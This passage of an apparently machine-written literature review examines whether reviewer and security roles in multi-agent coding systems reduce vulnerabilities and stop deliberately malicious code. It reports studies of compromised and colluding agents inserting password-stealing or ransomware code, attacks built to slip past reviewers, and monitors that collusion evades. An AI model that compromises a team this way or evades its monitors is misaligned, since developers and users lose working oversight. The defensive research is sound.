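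The reviewers did harm partly because each had to return a complete program, so an uncertain reviewer could replace working code with a broken rewrite. A Safeguard agent that can only block or approve can't introduce a bug in this way, though it can still reject good code. The hidden tests measured correctness, not security.

A security exercise in Song's follow-up compared the effect of changing the model with that of changing the role prompt. Three models audited two C libraries in the roles of attacker, defender and architect. The overlap between two audits, measured as shared findings divided by all distinct findings, averaged 0.23 when one model changed roles and 0.15 when different models played the same role. Both changes produced different lists, but nobody checked whether the findings were real vulnerabilities, and two lists of false alarms would also overlap very little.

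Another reason to use a different model as the checker is that a model may favour its own code. *Style, Not Self* (2026) suggests that this favouritism is mostly a matter of taste. In its experiments, models chose between two solutions without knowing who wrote them. When only one solution had a docstring, a short description at the top of a function, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose that solution 84% of the time, and 76% of the time when neither solution was its own. Once the researchers standardised the code's style, no significant self-preference remained. A different model may share the same taste, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

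In small experiments, chance can also make a second review look beneficial. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran several review methods three times on each of eight programs with planted defects. One two-pass method found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for a single pass. This difference would be significant if the runs were independent (p = 0.017), but repeated runs on the same program tend to give the same result. When Kwon treated each program as one case, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.0625). Two versions with identical first-pass prompts found the defect in 15 and 20 of 24 runs on that pass alone.

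### How shared mistakes limit a second checker

A second checker helps only by catching flaws that the first one misses, so it adds little if both tend to miss the same ones.

Suppose that each checker misses a share p of flaws. For a given flaw, let A be 1 if the first checker misses it and 0 if not, and let B be the same for the second. Both have an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The chance that both checkers miss the flaw is the average of A × B, which equals the product of their averages, p², plus their covariance. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and that product is p(1 − p) here. The covariance is therefore ρp(1 − p), and

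P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.2, so that each checker misses a fifth of flaws, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Calculation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 + 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.08 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.04 + 0.16 | 20% |

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, together they would miss 4% if their misses were independent. At a correlation of 0.5 they would miss 12%, which is worse than a single checker that misses 10%. At a correlation of 1, the second checker would add nothing.

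Dividing the result by p gives the chance that the second checker misses a flaw that the first missed: 20%, 60% or 100%. A Reviewer is in the second checker's position from the start, because every accidental flaw that reaches it is one the Coder failed to avoid. A Reviewer's miss rate on code from other sources may therefore understate how often it misses the Coder's accidental flaws.

The October data allow a rough estimate of ρ. In the run that produced the 56.7% figure, Opus 4.6 missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They both missed 65, which gives a correlation of about 0.3 after allowing for their unequal miss rates. Some errors are hard for any reader to notice, and that alone makes misses coincide, so the correlation doesn't necessarily come from similar training.

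Much more data on shared mistakes comes from outside code review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

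The 60% figure can't be used as ρ in the formula, because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while ρ depends on how often both are wrong. It does show that models from different companies share specific misconceptions, which is a problem for any system that treats agreement between them as proof.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in newer data on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A code review system could catch errors that only one reviewer notices by blocking a change whenever any reviewer objects, but every false alarm would then block a change too.

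### New information may matter more than a new model

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) directly compared changing the model with changing the information. The experiment covered actions that agents proposed from possibly faulty data, rather than code review. Two model calls had to approve each action. The table shows how often they approved unsafe ones.

| | Same data source | Independent data source |
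|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Switching models cut the approval rate for unsafe actions by about 11 percentage points, and switching the source cut it by about 41. The effect of the source was clearest when the shared one was out of date. Two different models reading it approved 81.7% of unsafe actions, but only 7.3% when one of them read an independent source. When all the sources were faulty, different models with different sources still approved 41.4% of unsafe actions.

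A code reviewer faces the same problem if its only evidence comes from the Coder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that checks which share a context and a model family may be "several views of one failure path". For example, a Reviewer that reads only the Coder's summary of how logins work can't notice that the summary is wrong, but it might if it read the login code itself.

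## Do security roles make generated code less vulnerable?

Giving agents security roles usually makes generated code less vulnerable than letting the same model write it in one pass. The reason is harder to establish, because the teams also make many more model calls. In some tests, a single agent that received security advice, or criticised its own work several times, did almost as well as a team. With the strongest models tested, the roles mainly increased the number of working programs, and only slightly lowered the share of those programs with a security hole.

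### AutoSafeCoder's early result

*AutoSafeCoder* (Nunez, Jha and colleagues, 2024) tested a team of three agents built on GPT-4o. The Coding Agent writes a Python program from a description. The Static Analyzer Agent checks the program for flaws, labels any it finds using a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and suggests fixes. The Coding Agent then revises the program, and the two repeat this until the Static Analyzer Agent finds no more flaws or four rounds have passed. Next, the Fuzzing Agent runs the program on many inputs to see whether any crash it. A language model proposes the first inputs, and ordinary code alters them at random. If the program crashes, the Coding Agent repairs it.

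Despite its name, the Static Analyzer Agent is a language model with instructions. A real static analyser is a program that checks source code against fixed rules without running it. Nunez and colleagues used one, Bandit, only to score the results.

The baseline was GPT-4o writing each program in one pass. On SecurityEval, a set of 121 Python tasks chosen to invite security flaws, Bandit found vulnerabilities in 59 of the baseline programs and 44 of the multi-agent team's. The paper reports this as a 13% reduction, but the number of vulnerable programs fell by about a quarter, and their share of all programs fell by about 12 percentage points.

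The agent team solved 144 of the 164 HumanEval problems, slightly fewer than the 149 GPT-4o solved alone. But Nunez and colleagues tested functionality on HumanEval and security on SecurityEval, so the scores don't show whether the safer SecurityEval programs still worked correctly.

Almost all of the improvement must have come from the analyser's feedback, because the Fuzzing Agent led to only five fixes, and a crash isn't always a security flaw. The analyser flagged 102 of the 121 first drafts. It approved 63 of those after revision and never approved the other 39. Bandit flagged fewer than half of the baseline programs, so either Bandit missed many flaws or the analyser raised many false alarms.

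Tools like Bandit may miss many vulnerabilities. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared two other static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, with human judgements of generated code. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable samples and Semgrep caught 54%. If Bandit is similar, both the baseline and the team left more vulnerabilities in their code than the scores indicate.

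### MACGen's four roles

*MACGen* tested a larger team and scored each program by running it. The Planner writes a step-by-step plan for what the program should do, and the Coder writes a draft from it. The Security Advisor first decides whether the draft does anything an attacker could exploit, such as handling user input or opening files. If it finds nothing, it skips the rest of its analysis. Otherwise it lists the likely weaknesses, looks up advice in a library built from published coding standards, and turns that advice into a few instructions for this program. It adds any quick fixes it noticed in the draft and drops instructions that would break a required function. The Coder then rewrites the program, and the Reviewer can send it back at most twice.

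In *MACGen*, each agent receives only the finished outputs of earlier stages, such as the plan or the list of instructions, and none of the reasoning behind them. The paper uses a program that unpacks files to show the danger of sharing everything. The program looked up the real path of a file that didn't exist yet and got an empty result. The functionality critic should have noticed, but it had read the security critic's comments and began to comment on security as well.

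The main benchmark, CWEval, has 119 tasks in five programming languages. Each task has functional tests, which check whether the program works, and security tests, which are designed to trigger one particular weakness. The table shows the percentage of tasks where the first program passed the functional tests and the percentage where it passed both kinds.

| Model | Works, one pass | Works, MACGen | Works and secure, one pass | Works and secure, MACGen |
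|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.7 | 79.8 | 50.4 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.5 | 74.8 | 46.2 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9 | 77.3 | 51.3 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 74.0 | 72.3 | 42.9 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (70B) | 65.6 | 63.0 | 34.5 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.9 | 53.8 | 26.1 | 43.7 |

All six models improved on the combined score, by 19.6 percentage points on average. Functionality fell by only 0.6 points on average, but the drop is that small because Qwen3-8B, the weakest model, gained 11 points. The other five all lost some functionality, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 7.6 points.

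Some of the remaining failures came from checks that were too lenient. For example, agents required a program to verify a digital signature, but accepted a family of algorithms where the program should have allowed only one. Others came from the benchmark, which rejected a respected method of protecting passwords because the method wasn't on its list.

### Stronger models gained mostly in functionality

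BaxBench is closer to real work. Each of its 392 tasks asks for a complete backend application, the part of a website that runs on the server, and the benchmark tests the running application with expert-written exploits. It uses six languages, bringing the total across both benchmarks to eight. *MACGen* also tested two newer models on BaxBench, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.

The last column below is calculated from the other two. It gives the percentage of working applications that failed a security test.

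| Model and method | Works | Works and secure | Working applications with a hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one pass | 45.7 | 21.2 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o, MACGen | 49.7 | 31.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one pass | 27.6 | 10.8 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MACGen | 29.6 | 21.9 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.1, one pass | 45.2 | 35.7 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5.1, MACGen | 62.5 | 51.5 | 17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, one pass | 58.2 | 42.4 | 27.2 |
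| Claude Sonnet 5, MACGen | 79.3 | 61.2 | 22.8 |

With MACGen, the combined score rose by 16 points for GPT-5.1 and 19 for Claude Sonnet 5, more than for either older model. Most of that gain came from applications that now worked. The number of working applications with a vulnerability also rose, from 37 to 43 with GPT-5.1 and from 62 to 71 with Claude Sonnet 5. A company that released every application that passed its functional tests would have released a few more vulnerable applications with MACGen, but also many more that were secure.

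The extra applications may have been harder to secure, since they came from tasks the model couldn't complete on its own. So the roles may have reduced vulnerabilities more than the last column suggests. Even so, a combined score can rise a lot without much change in security.

### What each role contributed

*MACGen* also ran GPT-4o on CWEval with every combination of Planner, Security Advisor and Reviewer. The table shows how many of the 119 tasks resulted in a program that worked and was secure.

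| Roles added to the Coder | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Planner | 65 |
| Reviewer | 74 |
| Planner and Reviewer | 78 |
| Security Advisor | 79 |
| Security Advisor and Reviewer | 79 |
| Planner and Security Advisor | 81 |
| All three | 84 |

A Reviewer alone added 14 tasks without reducing functionality. This is the most direct evidence here that a Reviewer agent reduces accidental vulnerabilities, because the model and tasks stayed the same. The Security Advisor alone added 19 tasks, but functionality fell from 80.7% to 74.0%.

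The Security Advisor and Reviewer roles overlap heavily. Once the Coder had the Security Advisor's instructions, adding a Reviewer made no difference to the total. Adding one to the Planner and Security Advisor gained only three tasks, too few to rule out chance in a single run. The Coder can avoid most of the problems the Reviewer catches if it gets specific advice before writing the final version.

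The Security Advisor can also wrongly decide that a draft needs no further analysis. With GPT-4o, it ended the analysis there on 30 CWEval tasks, and two of the resulting programs worked but were vulnerable. With GPT-4o-mini, it did so on 13 tasks, and three of the programs worked but were vulnerable.

### What the team costs

On 25 Python tasks, *MACGen* used about 221,000 tokens, which cost $0.91 at GPT-4o's prices, and took 28 seconds per task. The cost comparison doesn't include one-pass generation, but the number of model calls gives some idea of the difference. One-pass generation needs a single call, while a task that goes through the full security analysis needs about ten before any revision, including two to write code, five for the Security Advisor and two for the Reviewer.

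INDICT, an earlier system in which a safety critic and a helpfulness critic discuss the code, used more than six times as many tokens as MACGen. On BaxBench, its combined score came within about three points of MACGen's with GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.

RESCUE is a more important comparison because it has no team. It finds relevant security advice and gives it to the model that writes the code, for $0.23 on the same 25 tasks. With GPT-4o on CWEval, RESCUE passed 80 tasks and MACGen passed 84. When the researchers let the model's answers vary and averaged three attempts, RESCUE scored slightly higher, 69.2% to 67.0%. MACGen had a clearer advantage with GPT-4o-mini (15 points) and on BaxBench with Claude Sonnet 5 (10 points). Advice alone may be enough for short programs and a capable model, while larger programs seem to benefit from an agent that adapts the advice to the task.

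### Repairing real vulnerabilities

Basu and Staron (2026), in *Security in a Workflow*, tested similar roles on a harder task: repairing 25 publicly reported vulnerabilities in four widely used C and C++ projects, in files of about 700 to 20,000 lines. A Planner pointed an Analyzer to suspicious parts of the file. The Analyzer was meant to diagnose the flaw, a Fixer to write a patch, and a Verifier to judge whether the patch worked. They tested three open models with and without CodeQL, for a total of 150 runs.

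The best model, nemotron-cascade-2:30b, diagnosed 44% of the vulnerabilities fully correctly and fixed 19%. GPT-5.5 working alone had the same diagnosis rate but fixed 44%. In one case, the Analyzer correctly explained that a loop checked its position against the wrong limit, but the Fixer's patch kept the faulty check.

The Verifier often misjudged the patches. Its verdict matched the human assessment 69% of the time with nemotron-cascade-2:30b, 44% with qwen3-coder-next and 38% with gpt-oss:120b. Rejecting every patch from the best model would have been right about 81% of the time if the only question were whether a patch fully fixed the flaw.

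CodeQL didn't help overall. The best model's detection rate fell from 44% to 31% with it, and its fix rate fell from 19% to 13%. Across the workflows, agents found the exact vulnerable lines 56% of the time with CodeQL and 52% without it, but some of its output led the Analyzer to pursue the wrong problem. Basu and Staron conclude that a tool helps only if the Analyzer can tell which of its hints matter.

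Removing the Planner did more damage, cutting detection without CodeQL from 44% to 25%. The Planner was therefore the most clearly useful part of this team, but it is a short script rather than an agent. It searches the file for risky patterns, such as copying data without checking its length.

These differences rest on very few cases. The overall scores seem to cover only 16 vulnerabilities, since they all match fractions of 16, and no number of successes out of 25 gives 19%, 31% or 69%. If so, CodeQL reduced the correct diagnoses from seven to five. The study also can't show whether the roles helped, because it compares a team of small open models with one much stronger model. Basu and Staron would have needed to test nemotron-cascade-2:30b on its own to show that.

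### When a single agent does better

*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared seven agent systems running on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The two multi-agent systems, AgentOrchestra and OWL, both did worse than most of the single-agent ones.

| Task | Two multi-agent systems | Five single-agent systems |
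|---|---|---|
| Writing software (quality score, 0 to 1) | 0.36 and 0.36 | 0.39 to 0.47 |
| Finding known flaws in 115 smart contracts | 44% and 57% | 59% to 78% |
| Repairing 300 reported bugs | 3% and 10% | 5% to 54% |

SE-Agent, one of the single-agent systems, makes several attempts. The table uses its first attempt for detection and for writing software. Further attempts helped it repair bugs but lowered its software quality score from 0.46 to 0.15, so extra computation doesn't always help either.

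Yin and colleagues blame coordination overhead. Planning agents received too much information, and agents repeated each other's errors. But each system also kept its own tools, which explains much of the gap in bug repair. AgentOrchestra, OWL and the single-agent GPTswarm all lacked a tool for producing patches in the right format, and none fixed more than 10% of the bugs. Yin and colleagues conclude that specialised tools help more than specialised agents.

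The study gives reason not to assume that more agents produce better code, but it provides little evidence about security roles because neither multi-agent system had a Reviewer devoted to security. Every smart contract in the study had a known flaw, so the results don't show how well the systems recognised safe code.

Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, made a fairer comparison for code review. They took a system with 18 reviewers, each responsible for one aspect of quality such as security or readability, and merged the reviewers' instructions into a single prompt for one agent. Both versions used GPT-4o-mini on the same 328 Java changes. The single agent's comments were fully accurate 55.8% of the time, compared with 48.6% for the team, which used 29 times as many tokens.

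In a second pair of systems, which could also use analysis tools, the team's comments were fully accurate more often (74.9% against 63.6%), but fewer of them asked for a useful change. Language models scored the comments in both comparisons, and security was only one of many topics. Still, the first comparison suggests that splitting a review among specialists adds little when one reviewer can follow all the instructions.

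Security agents can seem more effective than they are if their false alarms aren't measured. In *MultiVer* (2026), an agent looking only for security flaws flagged 65.7% of vulnerable Python samples, while a team that raised an alarm whenever any member objected flagged 82.7%. But the team also flagged 85% of the samples whose flaws had been fixed, so its verdicts didn't distinguish vulnerable code from safe code.

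### Separating the role from the computation and the tools

AutoSafeCoder changed the roles and the number of calls at the same time, so its result can't show which change helped. MACGen's test of each role has the same problem, because every added role also added calls.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing control, a Self-Refine condition in which one model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own program without a static analyser. The paper compares this with two methods that use an analyser. FDSP gives the model a report from Bandit and has it try several fixes. Steering runs Semgrep after each new line, removes any line that Semgrep flags, and adds the alert to the model's prompt. The results below are for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks.

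| Method | Works and secure | Output tokens, relative to one pass |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 52.5% | 1 |
| Self-Refine, no analyser | 63.5% | 18.3 |
| Steering, with Semgrep | 64.4% | 1.7 |
| FDSP, with Bandit | 66.2% | 9.8 |

Self-criticism produced most of the improvement without a separate role or tool. The analyser's main benefit was achieving the same improvement with far fewer resources. A team that beats one-pass generation by ten points may therefore do no better than its Coder would if it could revise its own code.

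RiskyPy also favours analysers, because it includes only tasks where an analyser had flagged a solution. On the SecEvalPlus benchmark, Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, which left the model with almost no guidance. On BaxBench, the most common alert was wrong for the task. Semgrep flagged the setting that lets an application accept outside connections, but the tests can't reach the application without it. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though their instructions gave the task priority.

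Scoring code with the same analyser that guided its generation can overstate the security gain. Lunghi and colleagues made 12 comparisons on RiskyPy between analyser-guided methods and one-pass generation. The guided methods produced significantly more working programs without analyser alerts in all 12. An independent security check, which the researchers had validated against human judgements, confirmed a significant gain in only two.

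The best evidence that separation itself helps comes from a variant of *MACGen* that kept the same model and roles but let the agents share their accumulated reasoning. With GPT-4o-mini on CWEval, the combined score fell from 66.4% to 46.2%, the same as the model achieved in one pass. With GPT-4o, it fell by only two tasks on CWEval, but on BaxBench it fell from 31.1% to 22.5%, close to the one-pass score of 21.2%. In the two cases with large drops, the extra calls alone were not enough to improve much on one pass. However, the longer prompts may have caused the drops, rather than one role interfering with another.

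The one-pass baseline in *MACGen* also received only the task, without a request for secure code. This omission matters more with recent models. Blain and Noiseux found that security instructions barely helped older models. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, however, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) got a substantial improvement from one sentence asking for security best practices. On backend applications, the sentence helped all three agents they tested, which ran on GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In C and C++ projects where similar code nearby was insecure, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure implementations from 42% to 68%.

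Asking agents to review their own code helps too. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable code that agents had just written in those projects and asked the same agents, in the same conversation, whether it contained any bugs. GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra named the specific flaw 69.9% of the time on average. Without the question, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of cases, and the other two never did.

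A fair test would therefore compare a separate Reviewer with a Coder that is asked to write secure code and then check its own work. Khullar and colleagues' results on leniency suggest that a Reviewer in a new conversation would still do better, but none of these experiments measured by how much.

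## Do they stop code that is malicious on purpose?

A separate agent that looks for harm stops most crude malicious code, even when the same model would approve that code while checking for correctness. Telling every agent to avoid harm works well when the user is malicious, but less reliably when an attacker controls one of the agents. Results are weaker in real codebases, where ordinary review tools missed 21% to 58% of planted attacks in a 2026 test.

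### Why passing tests proves little

Bowers and colleagues ran each of their teams on the 164 HumanEval problems three times and averaged the results. After the Coder finished a program, a simulated attacker added the function that uploads a file of passwords. They tested one attack that added the function once per problem and another that added it again every time the Coder produced a new version. The table shows how often the function survived with GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of the three models, and how many model calls each team needed for all 164 problems.

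| Team | Survives one insertion | Survives repeated insertion | Calls, no attack | Calls, repeated insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 100% | 100% | 164 | 164 |
| Coder and tester | 92.48% | 100% | 347 | 350 |
| Coder, Reviewer and tester | 1.42% | 6.71% | 529 | 1,153 |
| Coder, tester and security agent | 0% | 0% | about 511 | about 514 |

The security agent receives only the final program, so the number of insertions doesn't affect it. It adds one call per problem to those made by the Coder and tester.

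A Coder working alone can't stop this attack, because the code changes after the Coder has finished. The tester didn't help against repeated insertion, because a test only compares the program's answers with the expected ones. For example, a test of a sorting function might give it 3, 1, 2 and check that the answer is 1, 2, 3. The program passes even if it also contains a function that uploads passwords, since that function doesn't affect the sorted list. The Coder and tester solved 96% of the problems without an attack and 97% with repeated insertion.

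The tester stopped a few single insertions, but only by accident. When a program failed its tests for ordinary reasons, the Coder wrote a new one, which no longer contained the harmful function. This happened far more often with Code Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, two small open models that solved less than a third of the problems, and only 24% and 27% of their single insertions survived. A better Coder made the single attack more successful because its first program usually passed and became the final output.

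A test could check for side effects, such as opening files or contacting other computers, but it would detect them only if the harmful function ran. In this version of the attack, the program never called that function.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a defence that does watch for side effects. A separate model judges what a program tries to do as it runs, and the system blocks unsafe actions before they take effect. Across 340 attacks on the machine where a coding agent worked, the defence reduced the success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. This protects the developer's machine, but it wouldn't catch harmful code that stays inactive until customers run the finished software.

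### A correctness Reviewer and a security agent

The Reviewer's instructions covered only correctness, yet with GPT-4.1-mini it let through only 6.71% of repeated insertions, or about 11 of the 164 problems. Bowers and colleagues think the model's safety training is the likely reason it caught the rest. The attack was also easy to spot, because a HumanEval solution is usually one short function and a second one that handles password files stands out. Bowers and colleagues had expected the Reviewer to catch every case.

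If each of three reviews independently had a 1.42% chance of approving the harmful function, repeated insertion would succeed 4.2% of the time (1 − 0.9858³). That is within the margin of error of the 6.71% result.

Repeated insertion also more than doubled the number of model calls, because each rejection led to another attempt. Every new version contained the harmful function, so a Reviewer that worked correctly would reject them all and leave the user without a program. The paper still reports 95.5% accuracy for this condition, so it seems to count programs that the Reviewer had rejected.

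The two 7B models let about 95% of repeated insertions through when they worked as the correctness Reviewer. But when Mistral 7B worked as a dedicated security agent, it caught every basic case and passed 99.39% of clean programs. It could recognise the harmful function, but it rarely objected when its job was to check correctness. Code Llama 7B improved less as a security agent, missing 63% of the basic attacks and rejecting 27% of clean programs.

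The change of role may not explain the whole difference, because the attack changed too. In the security agent's test, the program called the harmful function, so running it would carry out the theft. The correctness Reviewer saw a function that the program never called, which a model could more easily dismiss as harmless.

With GPT-4.1-mini, the security agent caught every basic case and passed 99.19% of clean code, although even a false alarm rate below 1% matters when attacks are rare. It also needed fewer than half as many calls as the Reviewer did under repeated insertion. But an attacker could manipulate the security agent into approving harmful programs, and in the worst case GPT-4.1-mini passed 72% of them.

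### The security role with newer models

In *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested the effect of the role more directly by keeping the model and the code the same. They built 199 cases in which an attacker gives a coding agent requests that each look routine but together create a serious vulnerability, and they confirmed each vulnerability with a working exploit. Models then reviewed the combined changes, either as a senior engineer doing an ordinary review or as a security specialist trying to break the software. The table shows the share of vulnerable changes the models approved.

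| Reviewing model | Ordinary review | Security-only review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.6% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.3 | 24.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 59.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.6% | 17.6% |

All five models missed fewer attacks in the security role than in an ordinary review. Gemma, a small open model, missed fewer in the security role than any of the four larger models did in an ordinary review. It raised false alarms on 4.6% of 608 real pull requests. GPT-5.4 improved the least, so the effect of a security role varies even between capable models.

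The gain is probably smaller than reported. Steinberg and Gal developed their attacks against ordinary reviewers, so the attacks tend to be ones that such reviewers miss. They also didn't let the attacker adapt to the security role.

### Malicious users and compromised agents

In the attacks by Bowers and colleagues, someone outside the team changed the code. In *Shadows in the Code*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied attacks in which the user is malicious or the agents themselves are compromised. They paired 40 ordinary software requests with 12 harmful behaviours, such as recording keystrokes or encrypting files for ransom, to make 480 cases. An attack counted as successful if the finished program could carry out the harmful behaviour.

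The tests covered three frameworks, all running on GPT-4o-mini. ChatDev and MetaGPT move each project through design, then coding, then testing. AgentVerse recruits agents for each project and has them discuss the work over several rounds.

The defence adds instructions for the existing agents instead of creating a new one. The instructions forbid them to access sensitive data without permission, make the software copy itself or insert harmful code. If the user is malicious, these instructions go into the agents' profiles, the standing descriptions of their roles. If the attacker controls some of those profiles, the instructions go into the user's prompt instead. The experiment therefore tests whether a team can police itself without a Safeguard agent.

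The table shows attack success rates. The rates with the defence are calculated from the reductions Wang and colleagues report, assuming these are percentage points.

| Framework | Malicious user, no defence | Malicious user, defence | Compromised agents, no defence | Compromised agents, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 93% | 20% | 71% | 26% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 5% | 84% | 77% |
| AgentVerse | 71% | 22% | 45% | 3% |

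The defence cut attack success by an average of 54 points when users were malicious and 31 points when agents were compromised. Much of that difference comes from MetaGPT, where the defence cut attack success by only 7 points when agents were compromised.

Compromised agents are harder to defend against because the warning against harmful code conflicts with their own instructions. An honest agent has that warning in its profile, which gives it a clear reason to refuse a harmful request, but a compromised agent reads it in a user's message while its profile instructs it to do harm.

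MetaGPT's layout probably made this worse. It sends the user's request only to the first agent, which Wang and colleagues think is why malicious users had the least success there. It would also keep a warning in the user's prompt from reaching the agent that writes the code. ChatDev and AgentVerse send the request to all their agents, and the defence worked much better in both. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits all three frameworks.

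The other agents may not catch the harm either. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that planner, coder, reviewer and tester agents accept one another's output as trusted input. A tester that receives a program from a compromised coder will normally assume the program is not malicious.

### Which stage to guard

Wang and colleagues compromised the design, coding and testing stages separately and in every combination. Compromising only the design stage did relatively little damage, and in ChatDev it almost never worked. The most dangerous single stage was testing in ChatDev and coding in the other two frameworks. Agents at these stages can put harmful code directly into the program. ChatDev's testing stage includes a programmer, so a compromised agent there can change the code after the coding stage ends.

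Compromising every agent was never the most effective attack. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because agents hesitate when their harmful task conflicts with the user's ordinary one. In ChatDev, test agents may also have become more cautious after seeing harmful code from an earlier stage.

The best single stage to give defensive instructions against malicious users was design in MetaGPT, testing in ChatDev and coding in AgentVerse. Guarding that stage alone worked nearly as well as guarding all the agents.

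One guard can be enough to stop malicious code if all the work has to pass through it. In MetaGPT, the design agents read the user's request first. If they leave the harmful part out of the plan, the later agents never receive it. In ChatDev, the coding agents also see the user's request, so a careful design agent can't keep the harmful part from them, but a guarded test agent can still object to the harmful code before the program is finished.

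The right stage to guard also depends on where the attack enters. Guarding MetaGPT's designers is a good defence against a malicious user, but it would do little against a compromised coder, which works after the designers. Wang and colleagues tested the one-stage defence only against malicious users, so their result doesn't show that one guard is enough when agents are compromised.

The reported protection against malicious users may also be somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the best of seven defensive arrangements tested. GPT-4o graded the programs, and its verdicts agreed with human ones on 86.34% of the 407 programs checked, all of which came from ChatDev with a malicious user and an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. With that much grading error, the 7-point cut in MetaGPT may not reflect a real improvement. The study doesn't report how often the defensive instructions made agents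 refuse honest requests.

A better model didn't solve the problem. Without the defence, malicious users of ChatDev succeeded 88% of the time with Claude 4 Sonnet and 81% with OpenAI's o3, but only 42% with Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues conclude that more advanced models are usually more vulnerable. However, an attack counts as successful only if the harmful code can run. With Llama 3.1 8B, nearly half the cases ended without a successful attack, a refusal or a harmless program. The weaker model may have looked safer partly because it often failed to write working software.

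### Instructions or a separate checker?

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), an early study of agents that introduced errors, tested two defences. One was an instruction to each agent to challenge the messages it received, and the other was an Inspector, a separate agent that reviewed and corrected messages. Using both together helped most in the two more vulnerable systems. The study dealt mainly with mistakes, such as buggy code, rather than hidden malware.

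Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, made a similar comparison with a newer model and real software. Several GPT-5.4 agents fixed reported bugs in the same open-source project at the same time, while either one compromised agent or two colluding agents tried to do harm. The team tested four defences:

- Security instructions told the agents to avoid harm.
- A monitor judged each action on its own and could block it.
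- A guardian agent did the same, but also remembered earlier actions.
- In the dual-LLM design, a second model summarised the output of tools to remove dangerous content before the agents read it.

The table shows attack success rates over 50 tasks per condition.

| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security instructions | 64% | 40% |
| Dual-LLM | 48% | 24% |
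| Monitor | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian agent | 12% | 34% |

The monitor and the guardian agent each cut a compromised agent's success by 60 points, even though the monitor ran on GPT-5 Nano, a much weaker model than the one it was checking. Security instructions made no measurable difference against the compromised agent. But in a separate test where users asked for malware, instructions alone lowered the success rate from 11.2% to zero. This matches the pattern in *Shadows in the Code*. Instructions can help an honest agent refuse a bad request, but they are a weak defence against an agent that an attacker already controls.

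None of the defences had a measurable effect on two colluding agents. Hagag and colleagues explain that each agent's actions can look harmless on their own and cause harm only when combined with the other's. The guardian agent's memory of earlier actions didn't solve this.

The monitor also blocked at least one harmless action in 28% of the tasks without an attack. The agents usually recovered by trying again and completed about as many tasks as before. Requiring stronger suspicion before blocking eliminated the false alarms but increased the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%.

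The attacks in *ORBIT* followed fixed templates and didn't adapt to the defences. Hagag and colleagues warn that this probably makes the defences look better than they are, so a determined attacker would likely succeed more than 12% of the time.

### Planted attacks in real codebases

HumanEval programs are so short that an added function is easy to see. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) planted 208 attacks in ten real projects, most of them in Python, and confirmed each attack with a working exploit. It then ran three review tools, on their normal settings, over the changes.

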